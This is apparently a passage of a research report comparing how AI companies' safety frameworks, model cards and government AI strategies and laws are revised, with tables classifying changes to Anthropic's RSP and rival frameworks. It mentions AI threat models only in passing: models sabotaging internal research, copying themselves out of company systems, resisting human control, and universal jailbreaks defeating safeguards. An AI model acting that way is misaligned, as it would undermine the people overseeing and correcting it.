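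Anthropic's filters do not exactly match its written rules. When it banned cryptanalysis in December, it also expanded the filters on three models and expected the change to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on Claude Opus. It warned that the filters might block some permitted work, including research in number theory and the design of new cryptography, and said it would keep refining them. A user who is blocked has therefore not necessarily broken the policy, and Anthropic can change what Claude will do for customers by adjusting a filter without revising the rule behind it.

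Individual exceptions are another source of unpublished changes. Anthropic may tailor restrictions by contract for some government customers, and OpenAI may exempt specific partners from some rules case by case. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for violations. It could adjust either without editing its rules.

None of the three companies publishes a full dated record of its filters and exceptions, so outsiders cannot calculate how often these change. The known cases suggest that operational practice changes quickly, but they include only changes that companies chose to announce or users noticed.

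### Model cards

Developers normally write a new model card for each release. OpenAI's release notes name at least six new models from 5 February to 9 July 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol. If each had its own card, OpenAI would have issued more than one a month, but that rate would not show how often the company corrects cards it has already issued.

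A single model card can cover more than one model. OpenAI published one card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. When it released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the existing o3 card because both used the same underlying model.

Companies sometimes release a model without a card or publish the card late. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later.

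A model card can also become outdated when the model changes but keeps its name. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.3 Instant in ChatGPT on 3 March 2026 and updated it on 16 March to improve its tone and reduce teaser-style phrasing. The company also offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI says in its *Changelog* that it will regularly update the model behind that name.

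A change in a model's tone may not affect the dangers described in its card. But readers can't tell from the model's name alone whether the published test results apply to the version now in use. An unedited card can be a poor guide to the current model even if it accurately records past tests.

In the largest well-known study of model cards, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed the contents of 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in 2024. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and found a moderate association between the new cards and higher weekly downloads.

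The study shows that many model cards were incomplete and that better ones might attract users. It does not measure how often cards are revised, and most models on Hugging Face come from small developers whose habits may differ from those of OpenAI or Google.

### How outside trackers work and where they err

Several services save copies of company policies and compare them for differences. ConductAtlas captures pages automatically, daily where it can. It extracts the text and stores a hash, a string of characters that changes if any part of the text changes. It then counts the sentences added, removed and modified, and rates the severity of the change. According to ConductAtlas, a language model writes the policy summaries, and no person reads them before publication.

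Open Terms Archive, an open-source project, compares only the parts of each page that its contributors specify, so that menus and links do not count as policy text. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, also monitors changes to AI companies' safety policies.

An automated record can count a website change as a policy revision. ConductAtlas (2026) captured the page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on 18 July and again on 21 July, and logged a new version with one modified sentence. The "sentence" was the box of recommended articles at the bottom of the page, which the software had joined to the end of the document. OpenAI had published a post about long-horizon models on 20 July, and the website had put it at the top of the box.

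The summary was also wrong that a link to the new post had replaced one to an article about teenagers' access to AI. In the saved text, the article about teenagers had only moved down one place, and an item about a bug bounty had dropped off the end. The change that ConductAtlas logged on 11 August had the same cause. Counting both records as revisions would give the framework two in its first 75 days.

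The captured page had only eight sentences, too few to contain the framework. OpenAI presumably publishes the full text in a separate file. If ConductAtlas does not also check that file, it could record every change to the recommended articles but miss a change to the company's commitments.

ConductAtlas began monitoring OpenAI's usage policies on 11 May 2026 and by 29 July had logged five changes that did not alter the policies. It logged a change to the language menu on 23 May, the disappearance of a list of languages from the page header on 25 June, and the list's return on 29 June. It logged an "acceptable use change" for 26 July, although the text was identical before and after, and another change to the language menu on 29 July.

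These five records are 17 days apart on average. OpenAI's own log has no entry for that period, and the version in force at the time lasted 387 days. Treating the records as revisions would make OpenAI's usage policy appear to change about 23 times as often as it did. ConductAtlas noted each time that the rules had not changed, so this mistake is mainly a risk for someone who counts the records without reading them.

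Other mistakes are harder to spot. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and ConductAtlas logged this as a modification of Anthropic's usage policy with a high impact on users. The record describes a government action and no edit by the company. A week later ConductAtlas logged the removal of a subtitle from the same policy and correctly called it cosmetic.

ConductAtlas described the provisions on weapons development in Anthropic's November policy as new, but Anthropic had already banned the design of weapons in the 2023 version. On 5 September, ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed several system cards from its safety page. The page had gained a "Load more" button at the same time, which probably hid the older links.

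Trackers can also miss real revisions. ConductAtlas's profile of Google DeepMind lists no policy changes in the past 12 months, although the company issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. The service may have started monitoring the framework after that date. If so, the count of zero covers only the months since monitoring began, although the profile presents it as a full year's record.

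Dates printed on a policy are not always reliable either. Somantix Ledger (2026), another tracker, found that the effective date on the terms of service for Seedance, a video generator, had changed from 21 April 2026 back to 20 June 2025. It suggested that the publisher might have restored an old version by mistake. A program using the printed dates would calculate a negative interval between the two versions.

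## Revision of government AI strategies and laws

Companies usually replace one version of a safety framework with the next, whereas governments more often publish a new AI strategy without withdrawing the old one, or revoke what a previous government did. Governments change their guidance for present use of AI faster. The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan each replaced some of this guidance after about a year, while most of their strategies lasted two years or more. These governments therefore fit the common view that near-term policies are revised more often than long-term commitments better than Anthropic or Google does, though the comparison uses only one interval between versions of the guidance for each country.

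A government can revise a strategy by issuing a new edition, revoke it, or leave it in force but act on newer documents instead. Governments rarely announce this last kind of change, so the best available date for it is the day the newer document came out.

| Strategy | First issued | Later texts | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan | October 2016 | June 2019, May 2023 | Revised twice |
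| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | None | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| US AI Action Plan | 23 July 2025 | Several executive orders | In force, with additions |
| UK National AI Strategy | 22 September 2021 | AI Opportunities Action Plan, 13 January 2025 | Superseded without repeal |
| EU Coordinated Plan on AI | December 2018 | April 2021; AI Continent Action Plan, April 2025 | Revised once, then superseded without repeal |
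| China's New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | "AI Plus" policy, August 2025 | In force beneath newer plans |
| Japan's AI Strategy 2019 | June 2019 | June 2021, April 2022; AI Basic Plan, 23 December 2025 | Revised twice, then superseded |

### United States

The US national AI research plan is the closest government equivalent to a company framework with numbered versions. The Obama administration published it in 2016, the Trump administration updated it 32 months later, and the Biden administration updated it again 47 months after that. The technology think tank ITIF (2025) says in *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* that the plan has always reflected the priorities of the administration in office. Even so, Biden's officials judged the eight strategies from 2019 broadly valid and added a ninth, on international collaboration.

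Trump's second administration wanted a bigger change. In April 2025, officials used the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) to ask the public how the "previous administration's" plan could "be rewritten" to keep the country dominant in AI, with priorities for the next three to five years. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also calls for a new research plan.

Congress required a strategic plan for AI research by the start of 2023 and an update at least every three years. If the May 2023 edition counts as that plan, it was more than four months late, and the next one was due by May 2026. The White House may have missed that deadline too, since its June 2026 list of Trump's AI measures did not include a new research plan, but the list covered only selected achievements.

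Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, covered the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. It combined long-range aims with immediate duties, including a requirement that companies report to the government if they trained models using more than a set amount of computation. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, 448 days after Biden signed it.

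Official sources differ on the date of this revocation. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump attributes it to an order of 23 January 2025. The government's list of AI orders, on the website *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, dates the "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions" to 20 January. The list also has no entries between December 2020 and January 2025, so a history based on it would include the rescissions but omit Biden's order.

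The rules for federal agencies took longer to change. The White House budget office issued instructions on agencies' use of AI in March 2024 and replaced them 371 days later, on 3 April 2025. For about ten weeks before that, the old instructions formally remained in effect although the order they were written to carry out had been revoked.

The AI Action Plan then became the main statement of American strategy. The administration drew on more than 10,000 public comments to write it, according to a House Science Committee hearing document (2026). The administration has since added to the plan without reissuing it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists later steps, including a December 2025 order against a patchwork of state AI laws and a March 2026 proposal for a federal legislative framework.

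The government lists eleven orders from 20 January 2025 to 2 June 2026, or about one every 50 days, which is close to the median interval for Anthropic's RSP. Most of the orders opened new subjects, such as exports, data centre permits and research on childhood cancer, so counting these additions as revisions would give a misleading rate.

The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, changed the direction of its AI policy. Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. He ruled out using the order to create mandatory licensing. An article on the legal news service Mondaq calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything likely to slow AI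 innovation. It attributes the shift to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Outsiders will struggle to track later changes to this policy. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and can therefore change the threshold without editing the order. The framework was final in August, but the government had not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public would not learn of revisions to an unpublished text unless someone disclosed them.

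A separate strategy for science and national security followed in August 2026. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) explains that Congress requires one after each National Security Strategy. This is an event trigger, but recent presidents have usually issued one National Security Strategy per term, so in practice the science strategy follows the electoral calendar. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* reports that officials will also write more detailed strategies for individual technologies. One for AI would exist alongside the Action Plan and could implicitly supersede parts of it.

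On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Agencies must change their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules are exempt and the legal definition stays the same for now (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). A program that compares saved copies of government pages could therefore detect many revisions, nearly all of them cosmetic. The order could still lead to a substantive revision, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

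The latest change came on 3 December 2026, when the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed the first deadlines for four central goals of their nonbinding accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Companies have until the end of December to hire external safety auditors. The accord remains voluntary, but outsiders can now check whether companies meet that deadline.

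### United Kingdom

The UK's Conservative government published the National AI Strategy in September 2021 as a ten-year plan. Labour won the general election in July 2024 and issued the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025, 1,209 days after the strategy was published and about a third of the way through its ten years. Labour built its programme around the new plan's fifty recommendations but did not formally withdraw the older strategy.

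UK AI policy also changed while the Conservatives were in power. In March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, they published a white paper that asked existing regulators to apply five common principles to AI. In November they set up the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Labour kept the institute, but in February 2025 renamed it the AI Security Institute and removed bias and freedom of speech from its focus.

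Guidance for civil servants did not last as long as the strategy. The government published a framework for their use of generative AI in January 2024 and replaced it 389 days later, in February 2025, with a broader "AI Playbook".

### China and Japan

China's cabinet, the State Council, set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 in its 2017 AI plan. It has never replaced that plan, but ministries and planners have added shorter programmes, including a three-year action plan for industry in December 2017 and the national five-year plan of 2021. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 has its own targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035, so China now has two sets of AI goals for 2030.

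China's original goal for 2030 was to become the world's main centre of AI innovation. That goal doesn't depend on any particular technique, which probably helps explain why it could stay in place after large language models arrived. Anthropic's weapons threshold has probably lasted for a similar reason.

Chinese regulators have issued binding AI rules in quick succession. Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on synthetic media in January 2023, generative AI in August 2023 and the labelling of AI-made content in September 2025. Regulators released the draft rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. Most of these rules cover new subjects and few replace an earlier text, so they are better evidence of how fast China makes rules than of how fast it revises them.

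Japan revised its AI strategy after two years and again ten months later. The next text, the first AI Basic Plan, followed after 44 months. The cabinet adopted it in December 2025 under an AI law that parliament had passed in May. The government intends to revise the Basic Plan every year for the time being, so the first revision would come by late December 2026. If it does, Japan's long-range plan will change about as often as its guidelines for businesses, which went from version 1.0 to version 1.1 in 343 days.

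### The EU's AI Act

The European Union also has strategies, but its main commitments are in a law, the AI Act. Lawmakers divided the Act into parts that different bodies can change at different speeds.

| Part | What it contains | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | Duties, prohibitions and the dates on which they apply | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
| Annexes and some thresholds | For example, the list of high-risk uses in Annex III | The Commission within set limits, unless Parliament or Council objects |
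| Guidelines | The Commission's reading of the law | The Commission |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Ways for developers to meet their duties | Independent experts draft it and the Commission's AI Office oversees updates |
| Harmonised standards | Technical specifications for compliance | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request |

The design lets the Commission update the rules for new models without revising the whole law. For instance, it can change the training computation threshold above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act. Experts wrote three drafts of the code of practice between November 2024 and March 2025 and finished it in July, 69 days after the Act's deadline.

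The first major revision of the EU AI Act nevertheless changed its articles, the slowest part to revise. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. The dates for these duties were in the articles, so only new legislation could change them. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) says Parliament and Council adopted the amendment on 29 May 2026, but *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) puts Parliament's vote in June. Either way, the amendment took about half a year, compared with more than three years for the original law.

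| Rule | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| At least one official test environment, or "sandbox", per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |

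Late technical standards were one of the main reasons the EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Without the delay, companies would have had to meet duties before the technical details existed. The delay therefore had little to do with new model capabilities. The duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, were not delayed.

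The 16-month delay is a substantive revision, since a company can spend those months doing things that the original text would have forbidden. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Her complaint is fair when applied to the content of the high-risk rules, which she thinks demand too much. Lawmakers also added restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The new prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

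### Elections and model releases

Changes to government strategies should follow major model releases if governments revise them because models improve, but should cluster soon after a new government takes office if elections drive revision. Ten changes from the five histories can be compared with both predictions.

| Change | Time since a new government took office | Notable model released shortly before |
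|---|---|---|
| US research plan, June 2019 | 29 months | GPT-2, 4 months |
| US research plan, May 2023 | 28 months | GPT-4, 2 months |
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 33 months | GPT-4, 7 months |
| US revocation of that order, January 2025 | Same day | DeepSeek-R1, same day |
| UK action plan, January 2025 | 6 months | OpenAI o1, 1 month |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | 6 months | Claude Opus 4, 2 months |
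| China's AI Plus policy, August 2025 | No change of ruling party | GPT-5, under 1 month |
| Japan's AI Basic Plan, December 2025 | 2 months (new prime minister, same party) | Gemini 3, 1 month |
| EU AI Act amendment, May 2026 | 18 months (new Commission) | Claude Mythos Preview, under 2 months |
| US order on advanced AI, June 2026 | 16 months | Claude Mythos Preview, about 2 months |

Model release dates are nearly useless as evidence of why governments revise their AI policies. Companies now release notable models so often that one precedes almost any government decision by a few months. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked Biden's order, but the Republican Party had promised the repeal in its platform six months earlier, so the model was almost certainly not the reason.

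Election dates are more informative, but there are too few of them. Two of the six American changes came within seven months of an inauguration. If the six dates had been spread at random across four-year terms, two or more would have fallen in that window about 21% of the time. This calculation assumes the six changes were independent, but they were not, because the Action Plan grew out of an order that Trump signed three days after the revocation.

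Stated reasons and known promises are better evidence of why a policy changed than timing is. They suggest that elections led to the revocation and that new capabilities led to the June 2026 order, which Trump signed without any change of government. In a summary of that order, White House officials wrote that new security considerations emerge as AI capabilities increase. The AI Act is an earlier example of new capabilities prompting a revision. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and Council added one during negotiations that continued through the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

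The two explanations are easy to confuse in Japan's case. Each of its four strategy texts since 2019 appeared under a different prime minister. This is weak evidence that politics drove the revisions, because all four prime ministers came from the same party and Japan changes prime ministers so often that texts a year or more apart will frequently have different ones.

These cases show that neither elections nor new capabilities are the only reason governments revise their plans, but they don't show which matters more. The American cases suggest that a change of party is more likely to end a policy and that new capabilities are more likely to add to one, but this is based on one revocation and one clear addition.

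The US midterm elections of November 2026 may provide another case. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but this does not let them revoke the president's strategy, and none of the frontier AI bills before Congress is law. They can still investigate, and the law firm WilmerHale tells clients in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) to expect more congressional oversight. It also advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress and regulators. An election could therefore affect what companies promise before it changes any government strategy or law.

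## What the revisions changed: comparisons of successive texts

Of twenty changes to the long-horizon commitments in Anthropic's RSP, which concern future models, ten weakened the commitment and five strengthened it. Of eighteen changes to its operational rules, six weakened the rule and eight strengthened it. The difference between the two groups is modest and depends partly on how the changes are classified. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have also weakened some of their commitments, and outsiders found several of those changes only by comparing the texts.

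### Scores for twelve frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Working at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, they adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A company gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

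Anthropic scored highest with 34%, for version 2.2 of the RSP, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%.

Differences of a few points mean little, since the researchers give G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, a governance score of 38% in their results and 42% in their discussion. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall.

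A score measures what a company has written down, and its conduct may be better or worse. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company with careful internal practices but a document that lacks detail would score too low. The criteria also measure whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company can earn marks for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

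The scoring method also affects what counts as a weaker text. The researchers give fewer marks for "may" than for "will", and fewer for general standards than for specific ones. A company that replaces a specific rule because it no longer works can therefore lose marks even if the new one protects people better.

### xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so Stelling and colleagues could compare versions. They found that both companies had weakened some commitments without a clear justification.

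xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final version in August. In the draft, it committed to having external red teams (outside specialists who try to defeat safeguards) test its protections. In the final version, it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. A commitment to notify law enforcement immediately also became something xAI "may" do.

xAI's draft set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded them on cybersecurity tests, and xAI then removed them from the final version. xAI could fairly say that the draft was not yet a promise.

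Google DeepMind's changes from version 2.0 to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework included the following.

| Subject | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Monitoring after release | Four named sources, including misuse incidents and further testing | "Post-market monitoring" |
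| Updates to the safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough | Red-teaming and revised threat models will lead to updates | Updates may follow if monitoring makes them necessary |
| Internal oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | The company may consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models |

These are only the changes that lowered the company's scores. Google DeepMind also added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its approach to models that might resist human control. The company announced that it had sharpened its threshold definitions, but Stelling and colleagues found them less precise. Both can be true if the company narrowed the thresholds to the worst dangers and removed the numbers.

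Anthropic kept a doubling in its threshold for automated research and has had to redefine it several times. Google DeepMind's phrase "historical rates" is less likely to become outdated because almost any fast pace could fit it. A framework can therefore need fewer revisions because it commits the company to less.

### OpenAI's second version

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion as a tracked category. It requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing these criteria but note that it does not explain why the excluded categories fail them, so readers cannot tell which criterion persuasion failed.

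The first version also had a workstream for finding new kinds of risk, because OpenAI thought its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Stelling and colleagues found no equivalent in version 2. All twelve companies scored 10% or less on finding unknown risks, so OpenAI's competitors had no strong equivalent either.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions make the clause narrower than a right to match the weakest developer, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

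Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models given further training for a particular purpose, and had left this change off its list of revisions. If he is right, readers could not rely on that list to learn everything that had changed.

### Anthropic's changes, classified

The table below uses Anthropic's change log to classify changes to the RSP one by one. A change counts as weaker if it requires less of Anthropic or lets outsiders check less, and as stronger if it does the opposite. Procedural changes alter how Anthropic tests or reports without clearly making the policy stricter or looser. Italics mark long-horizon clauses, which concern models or safeguards that were not yet in use when the revision took effect. ASL-2 and ASL-3 are sets of safeguards, and ASL-3 is the stricter of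 the two.

| Version | Stronger | Weaker | Clarifying | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | *New threshold for AI that advances AI research*; written reports on capabilities and safeguards; more internal criticism and outside advice | *Self-replication alone no longer triggers stricter safeguards*; *less specific ASL-3 safeguards*; *lighter ASL-3 checks for trusted users*; full tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed testing rules; no ASL-2 protection against distillation | *"ASL" refers only to safeguards, no longer also to models* | A case that models are well below the thresholds replaces preset tests |
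| 2.1 | *New threshold for weapons work by state programmes* | *No duty to define the next level's tests in advance* | *Research threshold split in two* | – |
| 2.2 | – | *ASL-3 security covers fewer insiders* | – | – |
| 3.0 | *Sabotage by AI added as a risk*; *Roadmap of safety goals*; *outside review of some reports on highly capable models*; regular Risk Reports; effort to match competitors' better safeguards | *No implied promise to pause*; *higher security only a recommendation to the industry*; *safeguards specified one level ahead instead of two*; *no safety case at the lower research threshold*; radiological and nuclear weapons removed | – | – |
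| 3.1 | – | – | *Research threshold defined*; *freedom to pause stated* | Use of staff feedback on Risk Reports |
| 3.2 | Trust can request outside review; Trust approves reviewers; Trust must receive briefings | – | – | – |
| 3.3 | – | – | *Threshold for novel weapons reworded* | Updates on single models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | Company must disclose redactions | *Research threshold excludes steady progress*; fewer staff guaranteed full reports; reports may omit the latest 30 days | Reviewers may divide a report between them | – |

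Some of these labels differ from Anthropic's. Under headings that began with "Clarified", Anthropic recorded that version 2.0 no longer required protection against distillation (copying a model by training another on its outputs) and that access controls and monitoring would replace intensive red-teaming for trusted users of ASL-3 models. Both changes require less of the company, so they count as weaker here.

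Other revisions could reasonably be classified differently. When Anthropic replaced preset tests with an argument that its models were far enough from the thresholds, it took on the burden of proof but gave up tests that its board had approved beforehand. In version 3.3, it reworded the threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern", which could describe either a tightening or a loosening.

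The change log does not list the changes in version 3.0, so the table's entries for that version rely mainly on a comparison by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for GovAI. They found that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks, and references to cyber operations, without giving a reason in the policy. The table omits cyber operations because Anthropic had only been assessing them and had never made them a formal category.

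The log for version 2.0 also leaves out at least two changes. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an outside comparison of the first two editions, the first covered "containment", including the risk of a model copying itself out of the company's systems, while the second covered only security. The log also omits a wider exception for competitors' actions. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second edition, it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic presented the log as a list of the most notable changes, but the wider exception mattered a great deal in the later argument over version 3.0.

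### Changes made shortly before a rule would apply

Version 2.2 narrowed the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to protect against. It took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the release of Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic never had to meet the wider standard.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log. The weapons danger it was considering required many people to use an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk. For automated research, the main danger was that a model would sabotage work inside the company, which does not require theft.

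This is a serious argument, but it doesn't rely on any facts that emerged in May 2025, so Anthropic could have made it when it defined the attackers in October 2024. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives a more ordinary explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some staff thought the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access to the models, while others thought it didn't, and he considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic probably had to decide what the standard meant because the deadline was approaching, and it chose the interpretation it could comply with.

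Fifty-two days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic dropped a related promise in version 2.1, which was to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. As a result, the move to ASL-3 no longer required Anthropic to have defined tests for ASL-4.

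The same thing happened in 2026 with the lower of Anthropic's two research thresholds, which covered a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend). On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Fourteen days later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which did some of the work the old rule would have required.

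OpenAI issued version 2 of its Preparedness Framework one day before it released o3, the first model it launched under the new text.

As with government strategies, a short gap between a revision and a model release proves little by itself. The Anthropic cases are better evidence because the company changed the clause that was about to apply. They do not show bad faith, because people often discover what a rule requires only when they have to carry it out, and an honest correction would then come at the same time as an evasion.

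Anthropic also relaxed some operational rules after failing to meet them. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It admitted that tests in one area had not been designed to show a required safety margin, and replaced the margin with a rough forecast. In both cases the company disclosed the lapse and the new rule together, so readers could judge the explanation.

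### Version 3.0 and the promise to pause

Before version 3.0, Anthropic described the RSP as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. In version 3.0, Anthropic divided the policy into plans it will follow whatever its competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

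The company's own plans include keeping at least its ASL-3 protections, publishing Risk Reports and pursuing the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The recommendations are more demanding. For example, a developer that reaches the threshold for automated research should make a strong argument that even a top-tier state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. That would probably require security close to Level 4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND.

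According to GovAI, Anthropic's new policy reversed the starting point for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with a high standard and could lower it if competitors did not adopt similar protections. Now it begins with a lower standard and promises to go further only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead. The two policies might lead to the same safeguards if everyone knew what each company was doing, but Anthropic often won't know. Uncertainty about competitors would have left the strict standard in place under the old policy, while the new one leaves the company free to continue.

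As the GovAI analysis emphasises, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. It also added ways for others to examine its decisions. If the company relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would pose similar risks anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

Version 3.2 gave the Trust more power over outside reviews. Until then, Anthropic had to obtain one only when a Risk Report covered highly capable models and had significant redactions. The Trust can now request a review of any report, or part of one, and must approve the reviewers. This strengthens the policy, because a body other than management can start a review before models reach the highest threshold. The review may be private, though, so the public might not see the findings.

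### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics argue that the purpose of committing in advance is to make a promise hard to drop once keeping it becomes burdensome, and that outsiders cannot rely on a promise the company can rewrite at that point. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that, in conversations over several years, Anthropic employees had said the policy would change as the company learned more, but had never described it as depending on what other companies did. The commenter considered the two very different.

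Anthropic's defenders reply, correctly, that it always reserved the right to revise the policy, but this settles only part of the disagreement. Reserving the right to amend a promise is different from setting a condition about competitors under which the promise will not apply. The first edition had only a narrow exception for an extreme emergency. Anthropic added the broader exception about competitors in a footnote in October 2024. The critics are therefore right about the original text, and Anthropic is right that version 2.2, which it replaced in 2026, was already conditional.

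Anthropic gives three reasons why the old policy no longer worked. First, its thresholds were ambiguous. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that it was high either. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic says it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

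Karnofsky adds that the old policy put pressure on the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds might have forced Anthropic to stop development, so everyone involved had a strong reason to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he felt the pressure. Critics could accept all of this and conclude instead that someone outside the company should decide when a model has crossed a threshold.

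He also denies that the change was a last-minute escape from the old rules. He began pushing for it in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and thought that waiting until the old rules applied would send a worse signal to other companies. On his account, version 3.0 came early for the highest thresholds but late for the lower research threshold, which Anthropic was already struggling to rule out.

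Williams and Freund, whose views are their own and not GovAI's, disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive after studying it. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use its exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last because they think it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. They already thought a pause was unlikely under the old text.

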